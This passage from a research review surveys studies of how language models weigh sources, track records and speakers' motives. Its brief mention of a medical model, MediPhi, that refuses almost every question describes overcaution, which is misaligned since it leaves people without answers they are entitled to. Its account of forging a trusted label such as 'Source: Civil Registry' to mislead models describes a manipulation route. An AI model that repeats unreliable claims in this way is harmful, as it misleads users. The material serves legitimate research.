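A model's stated preference between two sources does not always match its behaviour when it has to settle a conflict between them. Schuster and colleagues gave models pairs of source names without any claims and asked questions such as "Who should one believe more?" They compared the answers with the models' behaviour for 15 contrasts between sources in each of 13 models, 195 comparisons in all. In 139 of them, the stated preference had the same direction as the behaviour and was significantly stronger. In 38, the stated preference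 and the behaviour significantly favoured opposite sources.

Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B sided with younger people over older ones when two tables disagreed, but named the older people as more credible when asked. In most such reversals, a model that had behaved differently from the others gave the usual answer when asked directly. As a result, the models agreed more in what they stated (W = 0.77) than in what they did (W = 0.59). A tester who only asked the models would overestimate how strongly they rank sources and how similar their rankings are.

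Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found a more serious gap between judgement and behaviour. They had GPT-4o write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of seven sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and unattributed conspiracy writing. Each document carried a web address or the label "unknown". Because the writing style changed along with the name, the test can't isolate the name's effect, but it is closer to what a model encounters when it searches the web.

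The prompt always told the model to discard untrustworthy sources. In one task, only an untrustworthy document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to reply "I don't know". In another, an untrustworthy document contradicted a reliable one. In the third, the model wrote a factual summary from two documents and was supposed to leave out anything found only in the untrustworthy one. The table shows how often models failed when the untrustworthy document was fan fiction and any reliable one came from *Britannica*.

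| Model | Fan fiction only | Fan fiction contradicts *Britannica* | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

When *Britannica* and a piece of fan fiction disagreed, OpenAI's o3 almost always chose *Britannica*, so it could evidently tell which source was better. But when only the fan fiction gave a figure for an agency's budget, o3 nearly always repeated it, because it ranked sources without requiring them to meet a minimum standard.

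All the models could identify the better sources when asked separately. In one summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction was "not a factual source" and should be used with caution. Its final summary still said that the agency might run a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which only the fan fiction mentioned. The gap between how models judged sources and how they used them was smaller in models that reason at length before answering, but o3's summaries show that it remained.

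Ahdritz and Kleiman counted every reply except the reliable source's answer as a failure, so the failure rates for contradictions include replies of "I don't know". In a version with real news articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 24% of the time, but it answered "I don't know" in 22% of cases, so it rarely repeated the unreliable article. In one such case, the articles disagreed about the colour of Colin Powell's shirt, a detail the researchers had inserted into both. Asked to explain its reply, Gemini said that the Reuters article was more trustworthy but that the documents conflicted. Gemini did not use what it knew about Reuters, but declining to answer was a much less harmful mistake than repeating an unreliable claim.

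### Real news outlets, one at a time

A model can fail to favour reliable sources because it doesn't know which ones are reliable, or because it knows but doesn't use that knowledge. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two problems separately. They chose 132 real news outlets and scored their reliability by combining several published ratings. They included equal numbers of high- and low-reliability outlets at each of three levels of popularity, so that an outlet's popularity gave almost no information about its reliability.

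The researchers asked each of 13 models a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a named outlet had given a figure, and asked for its answer again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. They measured source discernment as the rank correlation between the outlet's reliability and the size of the change in the model's answer. A value of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a more reliable outlet always produced a larger change.

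Every model scored between 0.02 and 0.06. The answers varied widely in size, which could hide an effect of the source. But when Ashkinaze and colleagues compared outlets on the same question with the same multiplier, the more reliable outlet still produced the larger change only 51% or 52% of the time. The models responded somewhat more to popularity (a correlation of 0.07) than to reliability (0.03). Popularity may be a useful shortcut on the wider web if well-known outlets are more often accurate, but it could not help here.

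To find the cause, the researchers had models rate each outlet's reliability before revising their answers. These ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published ones, so they were informative but often wrong. With this prompt, source discernment rose to 0.089, or 0.46 when measured against the models' own ratings. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models misjudge reliability and also fail to apply their judgements fully.

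The score of 0.46 is hard to interpret. A score of 1 would be the wrong target, because a sensible listener also considers how plausible the claim is and how sure it was of its own answer. The models rated the outlets while revising their answers, so they may have rated an outlet lower because its claim looked wrong. Such a rating would match how much the model changed its answer without reflecting any knowledge of the outlet.

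Newer and larger models were better at judging claims than matched older and smaller ones, but no better at source discernment. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, kept a correct answer when given a false claim 92% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also correlated the size of each change in a model's answer with how much closer the claimed figure was to the truth than the model's first answer. GPT-5 had the highest correlation, at 0.22, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest, at −0.25.

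Ashkinaze and colleagues treat 0 as chance on this measure, but a model that started with the right answer and always adopted the claim would have a correlation of −1, because the most mistaken claims would move it furthest. A model that scores near 0 may therefore be resisting bad figures a fair amount.

These weak effects seem to conflict with the firm ranking that Schuster and colleagues found, but their models compared two sources side by side, while these models saw one outlet at a time and weighed it against their own answer. Similarly, models in the SMeL Test used the source far more when two documents disagreed than when there was only one. News outlets are also more alike than a government registry and a random username. Merely suggesting an answer can also move a model, whatever the source. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models shifted towards the suggested option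 even when the prompt described its source as 0% reliable.

### Doctors' notes and Reddit posts

In one medical study, the source of a claim appeared to matter a great deal. *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with about 3.4 million prompts containing false medical information. Some prompts used real hospital discharge notes into which doctors had inserted one false recommendation, such as drinking a glass of cold milk every day to soothe the oesophagus. Others contained health myths from Reddit. Dennstädt's news report on the study, *Medical False Statements*, gives acceptance rates of 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the Reddit posts.

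Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said that AI systems "can treat confident medical language as true by default", according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). That may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the two sets contained different false claims. A myth that circulates on Reddit has probably been debunked many times in the models' training data, whereas a doctor made up the advice about milk for the study. This difference may explain why the models rejected more of the Reddit posts. The notes also contained a single false sentence among many true ones, which makes it easier to miss.

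A better test of authority in the same study kept the claim the same and added a sentence supporting it. Models accepted false claims more often when told that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed them. Telling them that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points on average. The models thus reacted very differently to an appeal to popularity than to an outlet's actual popularity or a large follower count. One explanation is that "many people believe this" is a familiar sign of a bad argument, unlike a circulation figure, which isn't an argument.

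Models also differed greatly in how often they accepted false claims. Dennstädt reports that GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of them overall, while Gemma 3 4B accepted more than 60%. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything, so a low rate isn't enough to recommend a model.

### Whether ranking sources by type is vigilance or a stereotype

A listener who knows nothing about a particular source still has to decide how much to trust it at first, and the kind of source is often the best guide available. A civil registry records births, so it will usually have the right birth date, while an anonymous user may never have met the person. Trusting both equally would ignore useful evidence. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 language model users in the United States, and most endorsed the principle that a model should change its answer more for a more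 reliable source.

The registry of Silverbine Heights doesn't exist, so it has no track record. The models' trust in it can only come from what they learned about registries in general or about official-sounding names. That is a stereotype, though it may be an accurate one. Schuster and colleagues matched each agency to its subject, so their results can't show whether the models trusted the registry for its knowledge of births or for its official status. A tester could find out by attributing the date of birth to a fisheries agency. If the model still trusted the agency more than the person's own brother, it would be deferring to official status.

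Generalising from a type is harder to defend when the type is a group of people. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a model judged sources whose true reliability was 0.8. It declined to assess a source described as Black 46% of the time, compared with 9% for one described as white. When it assessed them, it gave the Black source slightly more trust, 0.85 against 0.81. But if each refusal is scored as 0.5, the reliability of a coin toss, the Black source's average falls to 0.69 and the white source's only to 0.78. A test that counted only completed assessments would have missed this bias. The result also varied with how the sources were described. When both were male professors, the model declined to assess the Black one more often, 27% against 10%, but both ended with an average of 0.77.

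A source's type is therefore a good reason to trust it only when the type predicts accuracy on the matter in question. Being a registry predicts accuracy about dates of birth, but a source's race or gender does not predict accuracy, though Schuster and colleagues found a slight preference for women. They recommend no ranking of sources, arguing that none is right in every context. They think trusting institutions is generally good, but note that private interests can capture an institution and that members of marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account. They also cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found an individual, J. Robert Oppenheimer, more credible about atomic submarines than a national newspaper, *Pravda*.

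An accurate ranking of sources protects a model only if the labels are genuine, and anyone can type "Source: Civil Registry" above a table. Suppose a real registry's entries are right 98% of the time and forged ones are always wrong. If one in ten documents bearing the registry's name is a forgery, 88% of those documents are right. If half are forgeries, only 49% are right, and the name is no longer a reason to believe them. Forgers will also choose the name models trust most, so the more firmly models defer to registries, the more a forger gains by imitating one.

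How much a model should trust a source label depends on who attached it. A search tool that records the address of each page it opens gives better evidence of a claim's origin than a user who reports what a newspaper said. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this difference by telling GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that they had searched the web themselves and verified the outlet's claim. Source discernment stayed about as low as before, so doubt about the attribution doesn't explain why these models made so little use of the outlet's name.

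## Stated track records and the limits of expertise

The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested may have made little use of a newspaper's name partly because they had only rough information about its accuracy. A tester can remove this possible cause by including the source's past results in the prompt. If accurate, a stated record is also better evidence than a label because it describes the particular source.

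### What a record is worth

A source that was right in 7 of 8 earlier cases won't necessarily be right 87.5% of the time, because eight cases is a small sample. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, use the standard formula for a coin of unknown bias. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, then after k heads in n tosses the chance of heads on the next toss is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

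Applied to sources, this gives an estimated accuracy of 0.8 for a record of 7 out of 8 and 0.5 for a record of 4 out of 8. On a question with two possible answers, the better source has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The other has a ratio of 1, so its answer provides no evidence. A record of 70 out of 80 has the same success rate as 7 out of 8, but it raises the ratio to about 6.5 because a longer record is less likely to be due to luck.

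Models may weigh the same record differently depending on its form. Li and colleagues gave nine models the results of coin tosses, either as a full sequence or as a total, followed by new tosses. They calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to each model. 64 old tosses should have been worth 64 new ones, but the values ranged from 20 to 53 for the sequence and from 9 to 151 for the total. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, the values were between 58 and 67 for both forms. This suggests that a model could trust a source differently depending on whether it sees a log of the source's past reports or a summary of that log, although the study tested coins rather than sources.

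A prompt can also state a source's accuracy as a percentage. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* sets a standard for weighing such a source on four-option questions. If the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, the likelihood ratio is 3r/(1 − r). The ratio is 0.75 when the source is right 20% of the time, 3 at 50%, and 27 at 90%.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested these three percentages by attributing wrong answers to the sources. Gemma followed the wrong answer 1.3% of the time at 20% stated accuracy, 8.8% at 50%, and 58.6% at 90%. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B responded little to the stated accuracy. Gemma's errors at 90% don't necessarily show gullibility, since a ratio of 27 is enough to raise an answer's probability from 4% to above 50%.

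### Exchanging two sources' records

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models act on a track record they can read correctly. They wrote 500 fictional cases in which sources report on facts such as where a binder is. One observer says the binder is in the upper cabinet, and another says it is in the lower one. The prompt also describes eight earlier reports by each observer, and says that later checks confirmed seven of one observer's reports and four of the other's. The researchers then swapped the two records and left the rest of the case unchanged.

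They asked 13 models which observer had the better record and, in a separate prompt, which location the evidence supported. If we call the two locations A and B, the effect of the exchange is

swap effect = P(model chooses B | B's source has the better record) − P(model chooses B | A's source has the better record)

An effect of 0 points means exchanging the records made no overall difference, and 100 means the model always sided with the source with the better record. The table shows results from the 300 most tightly controlled cases for the eight models that almost always recognised the better record. The last column comes from a separate test of whether models distinguish two observations from two copies of the same observation.

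| Model | Recognised the better record | Swap effect (points) | Independence effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

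Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol were almost equally good at saying which source had the better record, but only GPT-6 Sol's choices depended on it. The swap effects for these two models hardly changed when the analysis included only cases in which the model had identified the better record both before and after the swap, so misreading the records can't explain the difference between them. Misreading could explain some of the small effects among the other five models, which recognised the better record between 0% and 87% of the time. Restating the evidence just before the question raised the swap effect in two of the Qwen models, so the effect isn't a fixed property of a model.

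High recognition scores also don't mean that a model fully understood the records. When both observers had been right in seven cases, GPT-6 Sol called their records equal 99% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did only 4.3% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B never did.

### Why there is no correct answer

The cases don't specify where the binder is, so Zhang and colleagues don't mark either choice as wrong. The better source's likelihood ratio of 4 would make its answer the better bet if the model had no other evidence, but the prompt also includes a trusted record of where the binder was at 10:00. The observers' reports describe 12:00, and the question asks about 14:00. A model that thinks there is more than an 80% chance that the binder stayed where it was at 10:00 shouldn't change its answer because of evidence with a ratio of 4.

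The reports were also imperfect. In the swap test, part of the binder's identifying information was missing, as when a photograph shows only the first part of a tag. If there is an even chance that the photograph shows a different binder, which is equally likely to be in either cabinet, the better source's ratio falls from 4 to about 1.9.

Qwen3.8-27B could therefore have given the records some weight in every case, but never enough to change its choice. GPT-6 Sol's effect of 100 doesn't prove good judgement either, because a model that always follows the better record may do so even when the other evidence is stronger. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted check of the location at 14:00, all eight models in the table gave the right answer at least 96% of the time.

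Some effects are mistakes even when there is no correct answer. Moving a paragraph earlier or later in the prompt changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points, although the stated times were unchanged and paragraph order is not evidence of where a binder is. Exchanging the sources' records changed its choices by 0.7 points. For GPT-6 Sol, the effect of paragraph order was only 0.2 points.

### Two observations or two copies

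In the independence test, two messages came either from separate original observations or from the same one. Separate observations should normally count for more. They moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.7. Source records had the opposite pattern, with GPT-6 Sol responding more than GPT-5.4, so a tester who used only one of these cues to rank the models would get their order wrong for the other.

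However, GPT-6 Sol can take independence into account, despite the figure of 0.7. In this test both sources had the same record, either 7 out of 8 or 4 out of 8, and going from the worse record to the better one moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94.3 points. Independence could therefore change the average by at most 5.7 points. In a simpler comparison, two speakers either both passed on the same observation or each passed on a separate one. This difference moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points and GPT-5.4's by 75.0.

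GPT-5.4's large effect isn't clearly a strength. Sources that are right in 4 of 8 cases do no better than chance on a two-way question, so agreement between two of them adds no evidence. Yet the effect of independence on GPT-5.4 was only 7.2 points smaller with these sources than with the good ones. For Claude Opus 4.7, the effect was 37.7 points larger with the poor sources. Claude may have accepted the good sources' testimony after one observation, leaving less for a second to add, but that wouldn't justify its response to the poor ones. The best defence is that a listener who expects observers to be careful may attribute four errors out of eight partly to bad luck.

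### How far a record should reach

In these cases, the observers' earlier reports were of the same general kind as the new ones. People also give opinions on subjects outside their record, and a listener has to decide whether success in one subject counts in another. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested this with six models and a fictional village called Harrow. Two villagers, Oren and Teo, forecast the state of the river each week. A log in the prompt shows 20 weeks of forecasts and outcomes, in which one villager was right 18 times and the other 10 times.

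The models then rated how likely claims were to be true, from 0 to 100. Some claims were new river forecasts. Others attributed an event in the village to either a hidden natural cause or a spirit, such as a summer fever coming from the goat pens or from the spirits of the burial ground. Guan had the better forecaster endorse each claim in one prompt and the worse forecaster endorse it in another, then subtracted the rating with the worse forecaster from the rating with the better one.

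The formula for short records gives the better forecaster a 0.86 chance of being right on a new forecast and the other a 0.5 chance. A listener with no other information should therefore rate the better forecaster's claim about 36 points higher. The formula gives no such standard for claims about fevers or spirits, because the log contains no forecasts about them. In the last two columns of the table, the model answered as a lifelong resident of a village where everyone believes that spirits exist.

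| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause | Spiritual cause | Natural cause, as resident | Spiritual cause, as resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
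| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

All six models used the record for new forecasts. All except Llama also extended it to natural causes, but hardly at all to spiritual ones. Guan sees this as evidence that these models treat a record as limited in scope.

Some models may have applied the forecasting record too broadly. A good river forecaster may be a careful observer in general, which is some reason to trust him about the fever. But GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave the record about as much weight on natural causes as on the river. Llama's more limited use of the record looks more sensible here, though it was too limited. Even on other claims about the same river, such as whether the ford was once deeper, Llama didn't favour the better forecaster at all, while Haiku, DeepSeek and Qwen rated his claims 19 to 25 points higher. DeepSeek extended the record furthest, rating religious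 claims about the real world, such as that God answers prayer, 31.5 points higher when the better forecaster endorsed them.

### Spiritual claims that start near zero

The spiritual ratings might have differed so little because they started near zero. Before anybody endorsed the spiritual claims, the models gave them average ratings between 0 and 7 out of 100. A listener who is nearly certain that spirits don't cause fevers should stay nearly certain whichever villager says they do, even if the villager's track record is relevant.

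Guan checked this with the resident version, where the spiritual claims started between 26 and 63 and had plenty of room to rise. The gap between natural and spiritual causes remained for four of the five models that had extended the record, though DeepSeek's was smaller. Qwen's disappeared, so its earlier gap may have come entirely from the low starting point. The check is limited because Guan collected only one response per prompt. The new instructions also changed both who the model was supposed to be and what was true in the village, so a model may have been imitating a believer rather than reasoning about a world that contains spirits.

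### How a source explains its own success

Guan added a sentence about how the better forecaster made his forecasts, and left the forecasts in the log unchanged. In one version the forecaster said that he read a marked post in the water, and in another that a river spirit showed him what would happen. Crediting the spirit reduced his advantage on natural causes in all six models, by about 5 to 18 points compared with crediting the post. It didn't make the models trust him noticeably more about spirits.

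A forecaster who misunderstands his own success may still forecast well, but he is a worse guide to what causes a fever, so some loss of trust is reasonable. The talk of spirits may not have been the only reason trust fell. Haiku and Qwen trusted him about natural causes no more when he credited an intuitive sense of the river than when he credited the spirit. These two models may have been responding mainly to whether he had a method that somebody could check.

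Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it answered as a resident. It rated the better forecaster's spiritual claims 20.8 points above the other villager's when he credited his forecasts to the river spirit, compared with 2.0 points when he credited the marked post. In a village where spirits exist, 18 correct forecasts credited to a spirit are some evidence that the forecaster can communicate with spirits. Sonnet's ratings fit that reasoning, but no other model clearly showed the same pattern.

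### Speakers in and out of their field

Guan's other two studies included no track records and tested whether models match experts to subjects. In one, a scientist or a spiritual leader made grand but meaningless statements. People in an earlier study of 24 countries had rated the scientist 0.64 points more credible on a seven-point scale. Guan had each of the six models answer both as itself and as one of the people from that study. In 10 of these 12 combinations, the model rated the spiritual leader more credible.

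When Guan rewrote the statements with words from physics, such as "entropy" and "symmetry", the spiritual leader's rating fell in all 12 combinations, and the scientist now rated higher in ten of them. The new statements were as empty as the old ones, so neither speaker could know them to be true. The models were responding to how well the speaker's role fitted the vocabulary. A good fit is a useful clue to expertise when a claim has content, but anyone who wants to seem expert can choose words to fit a role. The study used only two statements of each kind, so it can't show how widely this happens.

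The remaining study looked at experts who admit they can't explain something. Survey participants had said how confident they would be in one of their own beliefs if a trusted expert who shared it called its explanation "unknown" or "a mystery". They expected their confidence to fall by 0.61 points for religious beliefs after either answer, and by about one point for scientific beliefs. When models answered as those participants, their confidence in scientific beliefs fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points after "a mystery", but their average confidence in religious beliefs changed by no more than 0.25 points. These answers are the models' predictions of how believers would react, not evidence of whom the models themselves trust, and the predictions for religion were poor.

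### Comparison with children

Psychologists have studied similar questions in preschool children. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic experiment, in which two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. Children then prefer to learn new information from the accurate person. This resembles Guan's new river forecasts, on which every model favoured the better forecaster. Zhang and colleagues' cases are harder because they contain other evidence that could reasonably outweigh a track record.

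According to *Development of strategic social information seeking*, some of these experiments also ask children whom they would consult and whose claim they accept. Researchers usually treat either choice as a sign of trust, which would be a mistake with a model such as Qwen3.8-27B.

A speaker's track record can also conflict with how confident they sound. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, tested 96 four- and five-year-olds, who generally preferred a confident speaker to a hesitant one. When the hesitant speaker had been more accurate, older children were more likely than younger ones to choose her information. Neither Guan nor Zhang and colleagues varied how confident their sources sounded, so their results don't show whether a model would trust a good record over a confident tone.

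Children also limit what they infer from a person's track record. Guan cites work by Koenig and Jaswal (2011) in which children didn't readily assume that an expert in one subject was an expert in others, but did assume that someone incompetent in one subject was incompetent in others. Models showed a similar asymmetry. When the forecaster credited a spirit, their trust in him fell on natural causes and barely rose on spiritual ones. Guan also cites Einav and Robinson (2011), who found that four-year-olds distinguished people who were right on their own from people who were right only with help.

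*Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* points out that it is less clear whether young children notice that two informants depend on each other. Children are also not always a good standard for judging models. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* notes that preschoolers also choose whom to learn from by attractiveness and group membership, neither of which shows how often an informant has been right.

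## Sources that gain from being believed

Joan may have been right about every Japanese print she has discussed and still be a poor guide to the one she is selling, because she built her record mostly when she had nothing at stake. To use her advice on this print, a listener has to work out what she would say if it were good and if it were bad, and both depend on what she wants. In Bovens and Hartmann's account of witnesses, the listener has to supply the probability that an unreliable source would make the claim anyway. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) derives such probabilities from the speaker's motives.

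### How a motive becomes a likelihood ratio

The speaker in their model cares about two rewards, the one the listener gets from an action (R_L) and the one she gets herself if he takes it (R_S). For each action x she combines them:

combined reward(x) = λ R_L(x) + (1 − λ) R_S(x)

Here λ is her benevolence. At 0 she considers only herself, and at 1 only the listener. She then imagines how a naive listener, who takes her at her word, would act on each remark u she could make, and she favours remarks that lead to a high combined reward:

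P(she says u) ∝ exp(β × Σ combined reward(x) × P(naive listener does x | u))

The sum runs over all the actions, and β sets how reliably she picks the remark that serves her aims best. A vigilant listener runs this reasoning backwards. For each possible set of rewards and each level of benevolence, he asks how likely she would have been to say what she said:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P(u | R_L, R_S, λ) × P(R_L) × P(R_S) × P(λ)

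If he is unsure of her benevolence or her reward, he adds up the possibilities.

Suppose a listener is choosing between two credit cards, A and B. The better card is worth 1 to him and the other is worth 0, but he starts with no idea which is better. The speaker may earn a bonus if he takes card A, and a naive listener would take whichever card she named. Let β be 4, and let λ be 0.2 for a stranger and 0.8 for a close friend. If the bonus is worth 1 to the stranger, recommending A brings her a combined reward of 1 when A is better and 0.8 when it is worse. Recommending B brings her 0 when A is better and 0.2 when it is worse. With two options, the formula gives her probability of recommending A as 1/(1 + exp(−4d)), where d is the reward for recommending A minus the reward for recommending B. She therefore recommends A with probability 0.98 when it is better and 0.92 when it is worse.

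| Speaker | Bonus for A | Recommends A if A is better | Recommends A if B is better | Likelihood ratio | Belief that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| Stranger | 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 0.52 |
| Friend | 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 24.5 | 0.96 |
| Friend | 1 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 11.8 | 0.92 |

The bonus removes nearly all the value of the stranger's advice, because she would have recommended card A whether or not it was better. It halves the friend's likelihood ratio, but the listener still has good reason to believe her. The bonus weakens the advice because it is another possible reason for the recommendation, even though it is not evidence about the card itself. Similarly, water on a window is weaker evidence of rain once you know that the sprinkler was on.

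The model assumes that the speaker knows which card is better. It would give a loving friend who knows nothing about credit cards the same ratio of 24.5, so a listener has to judge the speaker's competence separately.

### How people respond to bonuses

Oktar and colleagues tested the model on 77 adults, who imagined a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend and a romantic partner each recommending a card for a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Larger bonuses lowered participants' opinion of the card, but less so when the speaker was someone close. When the stranger stood to gain, their opinion of the card fell below the neutral midpoint. In the worked example, a bonus can make advice worthless but never worse than no advice, so participants were more suspicious than that simple version allows. They may have thought that a card is probably bad if its issuer pays people to promote it.

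The same three researchers extended the test to houses and medicines in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025). Across the 16 combinations of speaker and incentive, the average ratings of 626 people correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. However, a much cruder rule, benevolence minus incentive, explained as much of the variation in individual answers (31.9%, against 31.7% for the model), so people could have produced these results without reasoning about the speaker's choices.

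To separate the two accounts, the researchers ran a second experiment with 555 people, in which the card issuer split the referral bonus between the person who recommended the card and the person who took it. A listener who understands that both people gain should think better of the card as the bonus grows, while one who subtracts incentives from benevolence should think worse of it. People's ratings rose with the bonus. They correlated with the model's predictions at 0.96 in all three settings, and with the subtraction rule's at between −0.59 and −0.21. The researchers had explained how the rewards were linked and excluded 83 people who didn't understand, so the result shows that people can take a shared interest into account, but not that they would notice one unaided.

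### Advice and answers seen by chance

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, applied this work to language models. All three authors of the rational model took part. (The team is not the one behind ClashEval.)

The first experiment tested whether models distinguish advice meant to influence them from information they were not meant to see. Two players looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated how many more blue circles there were than yellow. The second player's pictures were noisier but had the same correct answers. After making a guess, this player either received the first player's advice or secretly saw the first player's actual answer, and could then revise the guess. The same model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played both parts.

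Both models moved further towards an answer they had spied on than towards one offered as advice, as people had in an earlier study. They also moved further when the players shared a reward than when they competed for it. But their instructions stated that advice "does not have to be honest" and that spying always revealed what the other player really guessed. The experiment therefore shows that the models could use a warning about motives, but it doesn't show whether they could work out for themselves that a competitor might lie.

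When the models reasoned before answering, they moved even further, covering over 60% of the distance to the other player's number in three of four cases. People had covered about a third. Wu and colleagues regard this as too much trust, but it may have been justified, because the models had information that the other player had a clearer picture, and their first guesses were right only 16% to 43% of the time.

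### Sixteen speakers and their incentives

The second experiment used the 16 combinations from the studies of people. The researchers asked a language model how good the recommended option was in each one. In separate conversations, they asked it how much each speaker cared about the listener and how attractive each incentive was. They fitted the rational model to those two sets of ratings and compared its predictions with the language model's opinion of the option. The table gives correlations averaged over three settings (finance, property and medicine) and several prompts.

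| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.608 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.349 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.326 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.288 | 0.266 |

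The four large models without built-in reasoning did best, and the smallest models did badly. The three reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) also scored poorly, which is more surprising. Some of the difference could be noise, since the researchers ran these models 10 times per condition and most of the others 40 times. But noise can't easily explain why DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.793 when it received the recommendation itself and −0.141 when it was assisting a user who had received it.

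A high correlation here shows that a model ranked the 16 cases sensibly, but not that it discounted advice by the right amount. If GPT-4o had rated every option two points too high, its correlation would have been the same. The experiment also can't show that GPT-4o was reasoning about the speaker's choices, because it resembles the first study of people, in which subtracting the incentive from the speaker's benevolence worked as well as the full model. A shared bonus would be a harder test of that reasoning.

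Each model also judged all 16 speakers in one conversation, where only the speaker and the incentive changed between questions, so it was obvious that these two things mattered. As with named sources, models may distinguish motives better when they see them side by side than one at a time.

### Three hundred sponsored videos

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took the sponsored segments of 300 YouTube videos and removed the names of brands and products. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B about each segment separately. The models rated the product, the value of the deal to the channel, and how far viewers could trust the channel. The correlation between the product ratings and the rational model's predictions was between −0.011 and 0.190, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with at least 0.845 for the same three models in the previous experiment.

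Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra material in a real advert distracts language models from the speaker's motives. Their evidence is that the rational model fitted the shortest quarter of the transcripts better than the longest quarter. For GPT-4o without written reasoning, the correlation was 0.386 for the short transcripts and −0.001 for the long ones. But the pattern is less consistent than it looks, because six of the 24 correlations in this comparison are zero to at least 14 decimal places. Real ratings of 75 videos are very unlikely to produce that by chance, so the fitted model probably predicted nearly the same rating for every video in those groups.

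A more basic problem with treating the low correlations as gullibility is that the adverts also differed in their products and claims. In the 16 combinations, only the speaker and the incentive varied, so a listener had no other reason to change its rating. With the adverts, a sensible viewer might rate a service with a free trial above a powder with vague health benefits, even if the two channels were equally trustworthy and had equally good deals. The rational model would count this as an error, because it leaves out what the advert says. Motives also varied less than in the 16 combinations, since every channel had a sponsor. A stronger model of the listener might fit the same ratings much better.

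The comparison between the experiments is also uneven. The researchers asked for each YouTube rating only once. Among people, individual answers correlated with the rational model at only 0.60 on average, although the averages over many people came close to 1. No human viewers rated the adverts, so the correlation for people is unknown. The experiment shows that motives explained little of how these models rated the products, but not that the models believed the adverts.

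### A sales representative's assurances

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) tested newer models with a source whose job gives it a reason to be optimistic. It used 100 invented sales calls from CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark of business tasks. After reading a call, a model had to decide whether the customer was worth pursuing and, if not, whether the problem was budget, authority to buy, need or timeline.

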